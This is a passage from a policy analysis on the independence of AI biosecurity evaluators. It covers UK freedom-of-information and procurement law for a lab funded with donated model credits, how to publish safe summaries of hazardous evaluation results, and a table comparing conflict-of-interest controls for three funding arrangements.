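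Britain's Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for commercial interests, but officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. The Act may not apply to the AI Biosecurity Lab, however, because it covers listed public bodies and companies that the public sector wholly owns, and the lab will be an independent non-profit. The government could remove the doubt by adding the lab to the list. Otherwise people might have to request the agreements from the Cabinet Office, which may not hold the lab's later correspondence with its suppliers.

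American agencies generally need legal authority to accept gifts, because a donation could otherwise let them spend more than Congress had approved. In its guidance, the British Treasury tells departments to record the gifts they receive and estimate their value. An independent lab might not have to do this unless its funding agreement required it.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 may not apply to the gift itself, because the Act covers contracts in which the supplier receives something of financial value. It could also be unclear whether the Act covers the lab. A body can come under the Act by receiving most of its funding from the public, but if the credits count at list price, public money makes up only £100 million of the lab's £300 million. Close government oversight could still bring the lab under the Act, though an independent body may be less closely overseen.

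The larger risk comes when the credits run out. The Act normally requires open competition, but it allows a direct purchase if only one supplier can meet a technical need. A lab that had built its systems around one model might truthfully claim that no other would work. Regular tests on a second model would give the lab evidence that other suppliers could compete.

### Publishing a summary when the details are hazardous

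An evaluator that keeps a dangerous method secret can nearly always still publish who commissioned and paid for the work, the dates of access, which versions of the model it tested and whether their safeguards were on. It can also state the general kind of threat and whether the model crossed a limit set in advance.

A summary might read as follows. Biologists spent 20 working days testing two versions of a model, one with normal safeguards and one without refusals. The developer paid a fixed fee. The version without refusals reached the evaluator's danger limit on two of five tasks, and the version with safeguards did not reach it on any. The evaluator withheld the names of the tasks and the models' answers. A government scientist who read the full report agreed that the summary was fair and that nothing had been left out just to spare the developer embarrassment.

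This summary would help an attacker very little, but a legislator could learn from it that the safeguards were important and that their failure would be serious. The government scientist's statement resembles the attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and it would be more credible if the law protected the scientist's right to disagree in public.

Even the conclusion can be hazardous, for example if it would point attackers to an unrepaired weakness in a named model. The evaluator could then tell the developer and the authorities immediately and delay publication until the weakness is repaired or until a set date, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow. A public body would have to approve any extension.

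### The controls applied to three arrangements

The table applies the controls to OpenAI's payment for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio's Detection division, and the credits promised to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab. The paid assessment would gain most from a guaranteed right to publish and from having someone other than OpenAI choose the evaluator. A longer term for the grant would reduce the pressure of renewal. The lab has the most unknowns, but it can still settle most of them before it opens.

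| Control | Paid assessment | Restricted grant | Public laboratory with donated credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Payment missing from the report; Kaufman disclosed it elsewhere | Donor, sum and purpose public | Stated values public; prices and expiry dates unknown |
| Recusal | Unknown | Detection staff don't review evaluation reports | Unknown |
| Firewall | None between the testers and the fee | Separate account, budgets and leadership | Unknown |
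| Multi-year money without conditions | No; the fee covered one assessment | No; one year, for Detection only | Length and conditions unknown |
| Publication rights | SecureBio's principles limit what developers can remove; contract terms unknown | No limits on publication | Unknown |
| Pooled fund run by outsiders | No | No | No; each company gives its own credits |
| Competitive procurement | Unknown how OpenAI chose SecureBio | No open competition known | None known for the credits; later purchases unknown |
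| Public audit | None known | None known | Unknown; depends partly on the lab's legal status |
| Legally required access | None known | Not needed for detecting outbreaks | None known; OpenAI can narrow or revoke access |
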